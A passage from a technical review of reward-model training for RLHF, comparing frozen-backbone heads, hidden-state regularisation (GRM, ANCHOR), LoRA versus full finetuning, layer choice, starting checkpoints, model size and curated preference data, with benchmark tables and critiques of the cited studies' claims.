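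GRM worked well in Yang and colleagues' experiments, especially with little data. When trained on 40,000 pairs, it scored higher on both outside test sets than the ordinary tuned model trained on 400,000. With Mistral 7B as the backbone, GRM with a linear head raised the average RewardBench score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 pairs and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. GRM also held up better than the ordinary model in best-of-N sampling and PPO.

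The extra loss might help because it preserves old features or because the model learns something new about good text from the chosen responses. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in the extra loss with general text from the web, books and papers. With 400,000 pairs, this scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment against 79.8% for GRM, which supports the preservation explanation. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5%, compared with 78.7% for GRM and 70.3% without any extra loss. The chosen responses may therefore help more than general text when data is scarce, though the two performed about equally on MT-Bench.

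Most of these models used LoRA. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained GRM on Llama 3 8B with full finetuning, and it scored 87.0 on RewardBench. FsfairX, which another group had trained on the same backbone and data, scored 84.7. Some of that difference may come from other training choices.

### Penalising changes to the hidden states

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, hold the hidden states in place directly. Their method, ANCHOR, passes each response through the model in training and through a frozen copy of the original, and penalises the distance between the two sets of hidden states:

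$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{y} \frac{1}{d\,|y|} \sum_{t \in y} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{original}} \rVert^2$$

The outer sum is over the two responses in the pair, and the inner sum is over the tokens t of each response. Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, d is the number of entries in the last layer's hidden state, and λ is 0.0001. GRM lets the hidden states change as long as they still predict text well, while ANCHOR penalises every change, including useful ones.

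Le and colleagues trained all their models with rank-16 LoRA. ANCHOR needed no extra memory in their test, probably because switching off the adapters restores the original model. The additional forward pass made training 14% slower. Full finetuning would also require memory for a separate frozen copy of the original model.

The experiments imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A small model learns from a dataset's original preference labels and then labels a second batch of pairs. An 8B model learns from those imperfect labels. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The training pairs come from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset, and the outside test sets are Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback.

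| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, rank 16 | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Plain LoRA, rank 8 | 75.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| Early stopping | 76.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Penalty on weight changes (L2-SP) | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Plain LoRA, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

ANCHOR is the best method overall when labels are imperfect, although L2-SP beats it on UltraFeedback. Halving the adapter rank helps only a little, so a smaller adapter is no substitute for protecting the hidden states.

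This is a favourable case for ANCHOR, because Le and colleagues also chose λ on HelpSteer3. Across all 24 transfers they ran, covering two model families and six datasets, their accuracy table shows ANCHOR beating plain LoRA in 17, and its average advantage was only 0.9 points. With Qwen3 8B trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%.

The average is small because ANCHOR mainly recovers accuracy lost to the imperfect labels. Even with the source dataset's original labels, the 8B models scored 5.2 points lower on the outside test sets than models trained on those sets' own data. Plain LoRA lost another 1.2 points when trained on the imperfect labels, and ANCHOR reduced that additional loss to 0.2. Le and colleagues report no run that combines ANCHOR with the original labels, so its value for ordinary reward modelling is still unknown.

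To check whether the penalty had preserved useful information, they froze the trained Llama models and fitted a new linear head to each, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. The head reached 75.2% on ANCHOR's hidden states and 71.1% on those of plain LoRA. They did not fit a head to the untuned Llama, so these results don't show whether either kind of tuning beat freezing.

Le and colleagues tried penalty weights (λ) of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the weakest penalty gave the best or joint best accuracy in all nine comparisons, which suggests that freezing is too strict. At 0.01, the hidden states stayed closer to their original values, but accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell by a point.

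### Head-only training and LoRA on RewardBench

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that freezing loses less accuracy. The paper presents a method for generating training data, in which a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into interpretable features, identifies features that the existing data never activates. A language model then writes examples that activate them. Li, Wu and colleagues trained reward models on this data and on data from earlier generation methods, first with only the head trainable and then with LoRA. They report results under both setups for seven generation methods, including their own.

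| Training data | Trained part | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own method | Head only | 82.7 | 69.6 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Their own method | LoRA | 94.4 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 76.2 |
| Mean of seven methods | Head only | 76.4 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Mean of seven methods | LoRA | 87.5 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 71.1 |

LoRA's average lead across the seven methods is half a point. On average it gains 11 points in Chat and loses more than six in Reasoning, and all seven methods improve in Chat and get worse in Reasoning. Li, Wu and colleagues write that LoRA consistently brings stronger improvements across the subsets, but their Reasoning results contradict this.

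The pattern would fit feature distortion if the generated data resembles everyday chat more than mathematics and code, but it would fit equally well if the model had learned the style of its training data. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only synthetic training data. For the human-labelled data, the head-only and LoRA tables contain identical numbers, including the standard deviations, so one table probably repeats the other.

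Head-only training also varied less between runs. With their own data, the standard deviation of the Reasoning score was 0.8 points for the head alone and 3.3 for LoRA. This would be expected if the head was linear, because its training problem is then convex.

The accuracy lost by freezing also depends on the task. When Li, Wu and colleagues used their generated data to train a detector of toxic text, it scored 49.1 with only the head trained and 62.6 with LoRA (area under the precision–recall curve, out of 100). In reward modelling with the same data-generation method, the two differed by only 1.5 points on average.

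### Earlier layers and larger backbones

Yang and colleagues' head reads the frozen model's last layer, which is closest to next-token prediction. Earlier layers may hold information about quality in a form that is easier to extract. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text. They froze the backbone, averaged the hidden states of the response tokens at one layer and trained a linear head on the result.

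Their training pairs need no annotators. The preferred response is a caption from the web, and the rejected one is usually the same caption with a deliberate error, such as calling a red fence blue. Labelled data was used only to choose the layer. The table shows that the best layer was never the last one. Its final column gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a preference benchmark for models that read images.

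| Backbone | Layers | Best layer, counted down from the last | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 28 | 4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36 | 6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 36 | 12 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64 | 12 | 72.4 |

For the 4B model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. This 5.8-point gain is probably too optimistic, because Li, Fan and colleagues chose the layer using the same benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points. In GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from a different family, it was 0.4 points. The standard error on VL-RewardBench is about 1.3 points.

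Attaching the head to an earlier layer also saves computation, because the layers above it don't have to run. In the 8B model, the head uses the output of layer 24 out of 36, so scoring a response skips a third of the layers.

Full finetuning was more accurate than freezing the backbone, even when the head on the frozen backbone read the best layer. Li, Fan and colleagues trained the 2B model both ways on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset labeled by an AI model. Full finetuning raised accuracy from 54.4 to 61.3% on the five categories, and from 67.2 to 72.7% on the VL-RewardBench pairs that don't overlap with RLAIF-V.

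Changing the training data helped the frozen head by a similar amount. When trained on 15,000 altered captions instead of the RLAIF-V pairs, it scored 57.4% on the five categories and 74.7% on the clean part of VL-RewardBench, which is higher than the fully finetuned model's score. But the captions are longer than the RLAIF-V responses, so the head was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

Larger backbones make frozen heads more accurate. The frozen head on the 32B model scores 5.5 points higher on VL-RewardBench than the one on the 2B model, even though it was trained on fewer captions. But tuned models also improve with size, so the gap between frozen and tuned models doesn't necessarily close. In Li, Fan and colleagues' comparison across sizes, full finetuning caught up with the frozen head on Multimodal RewardBench only from 8B upwards, so larger backbones seem to have helped finetuning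 more on that benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, the fully finetuned 32B model was still behind the frozen head, but its training had stopped after 150 of 400 steps.

The advantage of earlier layers probably carries over to text in some form. Qwen3-VL generates text token by token, and its last layers serve the same purpose as those of any other decoder. Li, Fan and colleagues also cite *Layer by Layer* (2025), by Skean and colleagues, for the finding that intermediate layers often provide better features than the last. The size of the gain on text is much less certain, because checking a caption against a picture is a narrower task than judging whether an answer is helpful, and most of the results come from a single training run.

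The best depth doesn't necessarily transfer between models either. The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, but their best layers are six apart. A developer would have to search for the layer on labelled pairs, and quick searches can mislead. In short tests on saved hidden states, reading only the last token did better than averaging at three of the four model sizes, but in the one full training run that compared them, averaging scored 7.5 points higher.

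With 400,000 pairs, the frozen Gemma 2B model trails the tuned one by 8.3 points. A gain of two to six points from using an earlier layer would narrow that gap but not close it. With 8,000 pairs, the gap is 3.9 points, so the same gain could close it.

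## What does full finetuning need, and how much does model size matter?

In the comparisons with frozen backbones, most of the tuned models used low-rank adapters. The results of full finetuning vary widely, even between reward models of the same size, because developers use different training methods, starting checkpoints and preference data.

### The training run, step by step

Training normally starts from a language model that already follows instructions. Malik and colleagues compared reward models trained on the same preference data from raw pretrained checkpoints and from instruction-tuned ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the reward model that started from the raw checkpoint scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, and the one that started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint scored 72.8. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 68.2 and 73.3.

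The developer then replaces the vocabulary output layer with a scalar head. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes a ready-made class in the Transformers library as the usual way to do this. The head has to read the last non-padding token, and a mistake here is easy to miss. Some software treats the first padding token as the end of the text. If the same token marks the end of a turn, the software stops at the end of the user's prompt, where a decoder's hidden state is identical for both responses. The two scores are then always equal, so the loss stays at log 2 (about 0.69) and the model learns nothing.

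The new head needs small starting weights. Suppose each of the 4,096 entries of h is about 1 in size. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 then give scores with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28. A short run may not overcome this randomness. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 100 steps at a rate of 0.000003 move each weight by about 0.0003 at most. Even if all 4,096 weights moved in the most useful direction, a score would change by only 1.2. The head would stay largely random for much of the run, which risks distorting the backbone's features.

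A head that starts at or near zero sends almost no gradient into the backbone at first, so the head learns before the backbone changes much. In the earlier example with English and French answers, starting the head at zero gives a final French score difference of 0.79, and the model still scores correct answers higher.

The learning rate and the number of epochs, or passes over the data, have to be chosen together. Malik and colleagues varied both on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. They trained it on the Tulu preference mix, which contains 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The table gives the resulting scores on RewardBench 2.

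| Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch made the model worse. At the two lower rates, a second epoch added about three points and a third added nothing. A second epoch added only 1.1 points with a different preference dataset and 0.3 points with Qwen 2.5 7B. Gains that small could be noise, since two of Malik and colleagues' runs with the same listed settings scored 59.1 and 60.0. Lambert says that training for one epoch is most common because it limits overfitting, but two epochs at a low learning rate seem just as safe.

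A model can also overfit within one epoch if many pairs share a response. For InstructGPT, an early chat model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so one pass over the shuffled pairs trains on every response eight times. According to Lambert, this caused overfitting, so OpenAI put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses.

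Large batches can save compute. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) raised the batch size from 256 pairs to 10,240 and switched to a constant learning rate. Final performance didn't change, and training needed about 35% less compute.

More elaborate losses have not brought consistent gains. For Llama 2, Meta required a wider score gap when annotators had a stronger preference, but Lambert notes that Meta dropped this margin in Llama 3 because it no longer helped much. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models based on Gemma 2 27B, and the one with the highest average score used the plain loss. They caution that this may not apply to other model families.

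The last step is to centre the scores around zero, since the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix their overall level. A constant offset has no effect in GRPO, but in PPO it can be harmful when the developer also uses fixed rewards or penalties. For example, if every response that breaks off early gets a score of −1 and finished responses average −5, the policy gets a higher reward on average by breaking off early.

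For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its annotators averaged zero. Another method adds a small penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + 0.01\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$$

The penalty adds 0.026 to the loss for scores of 1.2 and 0.4, but 406 for scores of 101.2 and 100.4. It pulls the average score of every pair towards zero, even when both responses are excellent, so scores on different prompts still can't be compared.

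### Early choices of size

InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward model had only 6 billion. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) explained that the smaller model saved a lot of compute and that training a 175B reward model could be unstable. Instability was a particular concern because the reward model was also the starting point for PPO's value function, a second network that learns to predict the reward. At 16 bytes per trained weight, a 175B value function would need 2,800 GB of memory, compared with 96 GB for a 6B one.

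A year later, Touvron and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for *Llama 2*. With the same amount of preference data, the larger models were generally more accurate, and accuracy was still rising as Meta collected more data.

One demonstration of DeepSpeed-Chat, a training system that Microsoft released in 2023, paired a 66-billion-parameter policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model, nearly 190 times smaller. Microsoft wanted to show how quickly and cheaply RLHF could run, so the demonstration is not evidence that a 350M model judges responses well.

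### Skywork-Reward-V2

Small reward models have improved a lot since then. Liu and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, using the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The table compares them with two earlier models, INF-ORM and the previous Skywork model. The last column shows the average score across seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench.

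| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6B | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7B | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 4B | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 1B | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3B | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 71.8 | 69.1 |
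| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 | 70B | 76.5 | 73.8 |

The 1.7B model has a higher average than the 70B INF-ORM and beats it on five of the seven benchmarks. But it trails by 8.2 points on RewardBench 2, where only the two 8B Skywork-V2 models in the table score higher than INF-ORM.

Some abilities depend on model size much more than others. Between the 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rises only from 71.6% to 77.0% in maths, but from 58.2% to 79.8% in factuality, probably because a larger model has learned more facts. The score for ties, the questions with several right answers, rises most, from 34.0 to 72.9.

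Liu and colleagues attribute their results mainly to the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs, many with unreliable labels, from public datasets. Human annotators checked a small part using search engines, language models and code execution. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. Finally, reward models trained on the checked data helped decide which remaining pairs to keep, relabel or discard.

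In a test with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs raised the score steadily. An 8B model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier 70B model.

Annotation quality made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 and added data from three groups of human labels. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. It rose by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good response should contain, and by 3.2 when they had the notes, external tools and the full checking procedure. The three groups covered different pairs, which alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. In a separate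 test, labels from language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 14 million pairs that had failed their checks and added these pairs to the training data. The Llama 3.1 8B model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were reversed.

These results show that a small model with good data can beat a large model with worse data, but not how much a 70B model would gain from the same 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues left that size out because of its cost, and they expect larger backbones to do better.

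### The starting checkpoint

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages after pretraining, and they can build a reward model on the result of any stage. The Allen Institute released a checkpoint after each stage of Tulu 3, so the stages can be compared. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and a final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify.

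Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, 2025) and Malik and colleagues trained reward models from these checkpoints. They used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Starting checkpoint | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
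| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Ahrabian and colleagues report that, in relative terms, SFT improves the score by 15.5% and the later stages lower it by 3 to 5%. In points, SFT adds 11.3, DPO takes away 2.6 and reinforcement learning takes away another 1.4. In Malik and colleagues' results, SFT adds 3.3 points and the later stages do not lower the score.

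One possible explanation is the amount of training data. Ahrabian and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a small dataset that rates responses for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Their head predicted each rating, and they combined the ratings into one score using weights chosen on validation pairs. Malik and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss and about 350,000 pairs, made up of the Tulu mix and 80,000 pairs that Skywork had curated for its earlier models. With that much data, the starting point may matter less.

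Malik and colleagues' runs on only one of the two collections weakly support this. In those runs, reward models built on the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than those built on the SFT checkpoint. But most of the search for good training settings used the SFT checkpoint, which gave it more chances to reach a high score, and differences of about a point could be noise.

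The two studies also disagree about which abilities change between the SFT and final Tulu checkpoints. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, the score for Reasoning, which is mostly code, falls from 85.8 to 78.5. In Malik and colleagues' results, the maths score rises from 57.9 to 61.7, while the safety and focus scores fall. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is another reason not to rule out preference-trained checkpoints. Meta also trained it with DPO, yet it is the best checkpoint in one column and within a point of the best in the other.

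The language model's age and overall training quality can matter more than the last stage of its training. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models, including three generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The table shows RewardBench scores for reward models trained on HelpSteer2 ratings.

| Generation | 0.5–0.6B | 1.5–1.8B | 7–8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 75.2 |
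| Qwen 2 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 86.5 |

The 1.5B model from the newest generation outscores the 7B model from the oldest by 3.4 points. Alibaba pretrained the newer model on 18 trillion tokens and the older one on 4 trillion, but it also changed other parts of the training. At 0.5B parameters, newer generations score no higher than older ones.

The best alternatives beat the Llama 3 model in their size group by 3 to 14 points. The largest gain came partly from size, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, twice as many as the Llama 3.2 1B model it beat. That gain was also measured in a second set of runs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which Ahrabian and colleagues found unstable and prone to overfitting. Across the 40 models, those runs scored 13 points lower on average than the runs with ratings. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.7 with Bradley–Terry, while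 Skywork's earlier reward model, with the same backbone size and loss but different data, scored 93.1. Runs this poor are an unreliable basis for ranking checkpoints.

Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours to try 40 checkpoints. To narrow the search, they fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's score from the language model's parameter count and four ordinary benchmarks: two for coding, one for recognising toxic text and one for following instructions. Among the top five to ten models, the formula's predictions overlapped with the actual ranking 18% more on average than those of the best single benchmark. They measured this on the same 40 models they used to fit the formula, so the formula would probably do worse on new ones, but it can still help a developer draw up a shortlist.

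### Changing size, checkpoint and data one at a time

A new 1.7B model and an older 70B one differ in all three factors. Malik et al. and Liu et al. also report results for pairs of models that differ in approximately one factor. All scores below are on RewardBench 2, and "combined data" means the Tulu and Skywork preference pairs together.

| What changes | What stays the same | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
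| Size: 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3, 26 million pairs | 61.3 → 78.2 | 16.9 |
| Size: 8B to 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct, combined data | 72.8 → 76.1 | 3.3 |
| Size: 8B to 70B | Tulu 3 SFT, combined data | 68.2 → 72.2 | 4.0 |
| Checkpoint: Tulu 3 SFT to Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B, combined data | 68.2 → 72.8 | 4.6 |
| Checkpoint: Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B, 26 million pairs | 78.2 → 84.1 | 5.9 |
| Data: Tulu pairs to combined data | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 → 72.8 | 3.4 |
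| Data: earlier Skywork data to 26 million pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 84.1 | 12.3 |

Size matters most among small models. Going from 0.6B to 8B adds 16.9 points, while going from 8B to 70B adds 3 or 4. The gain from 8B to 70B is probably an underestimate, because Malik and colleagues trained about 120 models at 8B and reported the best ones, but trained only five at 70B. Each 70B model took 1,280 GPU-hours, compared with 64 per epoch for an 8B model. Starting from a better 8B checkpoint raises the score at least as much as moving to 70B, and takes no extra training compute. On the combined data, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores slightly higher than Tulu 3 70B SFT, 72.8 against 72.2.

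Skywork's new data gives the largest gain in the table at a fixed size, 12.3 points. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pairs' quality from that of their number, and the training settings changed too. The experiments with uncurated data suggest that more pairs alone would have helped little. Adding pairs can also help by covering different skills. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Tulu data gives 75.4% on factuality and the Skywork data 62.5%, but on focus the Tulu data gives 76.2% and the Skywork data 92.3%. Combining the two comes close to the better result in both domains.

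The three factors also affect one another, so their gains don't add up. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu data improves Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 3.4 points but Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by 9.6. Almost half of Qwen's gain comes from ties, the smallest domain, where its score rises from 62.4 to 87.6. Llama leads by about six points when the models are trained on either collection alone, but Qwen leads by half a point when they are trained on both. A developer therefore has to compare checkpoints after training them on the preference data that the final reward model will use.

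## Do low-rank adapters match full finetuning?

On test data that resembles the training data, LoRA reward models usually score within one or two points of fully finetuned ones. The gap can be much wider if the settings are badly chosen, and LoRA has more of them to choose. LoRA also needs fewer resources per training run, which helps when trying several checkpoints on the final preference data, since each checkpoint needs its own run.

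### Rank, scale and learning rate

In practice, the adapter formula also includes a scale factor:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

According to the documentation for PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adapters, the rank r sets how much the adapter can learn. The developer also chooses α, which multiplies the adapter's effect. Dividing α by r should let the developer change the rank without retuning the learning rate.

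When a low-rank adapter of rank r is scaled by α/r, the first training step changes a layer's output by an amount proportional to αη at any rank, where η is the learning rate. The adapter adds to each entry of the output α/r times a sum of r products, each an entry of B times an entry of Ax. B starts at zero, and Adam's first step moves each of its entries by about η, in a direction that depends on the sign of the matching entry of Ax. For that input, all r products therefore push the output the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to r, and dividing by r cancels the growth. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate is roughly independent of rank with this scaling.

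Some developers divide the adapter's output by √r instead of r, and others set the scaling constant α to a fixed multiple of r. Either way, a higher-rank adapter starts learning faster at the same learning rate, so comparing ranks this way mixes the effect of rank with the effect of learning speed.

LoRA generally needs a higher learning rate than full finetuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer* recommends about ten times the rate and warns that people often forget to raise it when they switch to LoRA. A Mintlify-hosted copy of the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's RLHF library, suggests about 0.001 for reward model adapters, ten times the library's default. LoRA also sometimes tolerates large batches less well than full finetuning does, and a higher rank doesn't help, so Thinking Machines recommends fewer than 32 examples per batch. The batches of 10,240 pairs that saved compute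 in Skywork-Reward-V2 may therefore not suit LoRA.

The developer also decides which matrices get adapters. Many early LoRA models had them only in attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, rank-16 adapters have 13.6 million weights in total if only the attention matrices get them, and 41.9 million if all seven matrices in each layer do. Raising the attention adapters to rank 49 would make the totals about equal, but Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA does worse even with the same number of trainable weights.

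### Training and saving the scalar head

PEFT freezes every weight outside the adapters except in layers the developer lists in the `modules_to_save` setting, which it trains in full and saves with the adapters. The scalar head has to be on this list, usually as `score`. Hugging Face notes that PEFT tries to detect which layers belong there, but the TRL documentation tells developers to list the head themselves when they start from an ordinary language model.

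If the head is missing from the list, it keeps its random starting weights throughout training. The loss can still fall and accuracy can still rise, because the adapters learn to separate chosen from rejected responses along the random vector w. But the saved file contains only the adapters, so loading the model again creates a different random head. Hugging Face warns that this produces completely different results.

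The new head can't use what the adapters learned. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so the new head's scores reflect less than 2% of the separation that training created along the old weight vector w, and are as likely to reverse it as to preserve it. The model still returns plausible numbers without an error message. A developer can catch the problem by comparing the scores of a few responses before saving the model and after loading it.

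A low-rank adapter on the head would be pointless. The head's weight matrix has one row and 4,096 columns, so a rank-16 adapter would have 65,552 weights, 16 times as many as the head.

### Google's comparison of LoRA and full finetuning

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models both ways on the same data. They used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 language model, called XXS, XS and S, and put adapters only on the attention matrices. Three of the datasets contain preference pairs:

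- 42,000 comparisons of how harmless two responses are, from Anthropic
- the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), with 349,000 training pairs of Reddit comments, in which the preferred comment received more votes
- 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts

In a fourth task, the reward model judges whether an action on an Android phone is correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three sizes, with the mean across the four tasks in the last column.

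| Trained part | Harmlessness | SHP | Summaries | Phone actions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 | 82.9 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 | 81.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.0 | 82.5 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 | 83.0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 | 81.2 |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full finetuning. LoRA does match it on average at rank 4, but that was the best of the four ranks tested. Averaged over all four ranks, LoRA scores 0.9 points below full finetuning. Full finetuning also beats every rank on SHP and on phone actions. Its lead on SHP is 1.0 to 2.3 points, and each score has a standard error of only 0.3 points because the test split has about 18,400 pairs. The lead could still come from random differences between training runs, because the study reports one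 figure per setting and no spread.

Changing the rank had little effect. Even rank 1 was only 1.7 points behind full finetuning on average, and rank 16 did no better than rank 4 on three of the four tasks. In the same study, a reward model for questions about images, built on Gemini Pro, scored 0.6 to 1.2 points lower with LoRA than with full finetuning at every rank from 1 to 32.

Sidahmed and colleagues also report that LoRA comes closer to full finetuning as the backbone grows. Their rank 4 results, which cover three tasks at all three backbone sizes, only partly support this. The table shows LoRA's accuracy minus full finetuning's, in percentage points.

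| Task | XXS | XS | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | −2.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Summaries | −2.2 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Phone actions | +1.4 | +1.1 | −1.9 |

LoRA catches up on summaries, and mostly on SHP, but on phone actions it starts ahead and falls behind.

Sidahmed and colleagues' results agree with the advice to raise the learning rate for LoRA. They tried five rates on the harmlessness data, and the best was 0.00001 for full finetuning and 0.0002 for LoRA. On summaries, LoRA's best rate was ten times that of full finetuning. If they had used 0.00001 for both methods, LoRA would probably have looked worse.

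### Why LoRA trained faster than expected

LoRA trained 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as full finetuning on the four PaLM 2 tasks and 1.15 times as fast on the image questions. The highest of these figures is the "up to 90% faster" in the paper's summary, which means 47% less time per step. Both methods needed a similar number of steps. LoRA reduced peak memory by 44% to 57% on the PaLM 2 tasks and by 26% on the image questions, although the figure in the summary is "up to 50%".

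For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N operations per token with full finetuning and about 4N with low-rank adapters, so by this count adapters are at most 1.5 times as fast. The count omits the time that full finetuning spends updating all the weights and moving data between processors.

For the 8B model from the cost estimates, with 16 pairs (16,000 tokens) per GPU in each step, the arithmetic takes 1.8 seconds in full finetuning and 1.2 seconds with LoRA at 400 trillion operations per second. If several GPUs share the fully finetuned model using the *ZeRO* method, each one also has to send about 45 GB of weights and gradients per step. LoRA exchanges only the adapters' gradients, which take up 84 MB at rank 16. At 50 GB per second, a realistic speed between servers, the exchange adds 0.9 seconds to full finetuning and makes LoRA 2.25 times as fast. Links inside one server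 can be nine times faster, and LoRA is then about 1.6 times as fast. Real speed-ups are likely to be lower because software can do some of the exchange during the arithmetic.

Adapting only the attention matrices also saves time. Zhu and colleagues found that a layer with an adapter took 3.2 units of time, compared with 3 for full finetuning and 2 for a frozen layer without an adapter. But the attention matrices contain only 19% of the weights in a Llama 3.1 8B layer. If adapters slow down only those matrices, the average falls to about 2.2 units. Google doesn't publish PaLM 2's dimensions, so the share may differ in that model.

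### A 7B model on which LoRA did poorly

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that training only LoRA adapters on an instruction-following, first-generation Llama 7B "does not perform well". So they first finetuned the whole model on preference pairs with noisy simulated labels, then trained adapters and heads on a second set with human labels. Their main text doesn't give the accuracy of LoRA alone, or the adapters' rank or learning rate.

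Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the starting checkpoint, which had no earlier training in predicting rewards. That can't be the whole reason, because the PaLM 2 models had no such training either, and neither did the chat models on which Yang and colleagues and Le and colleagues successfully trained LoRA.

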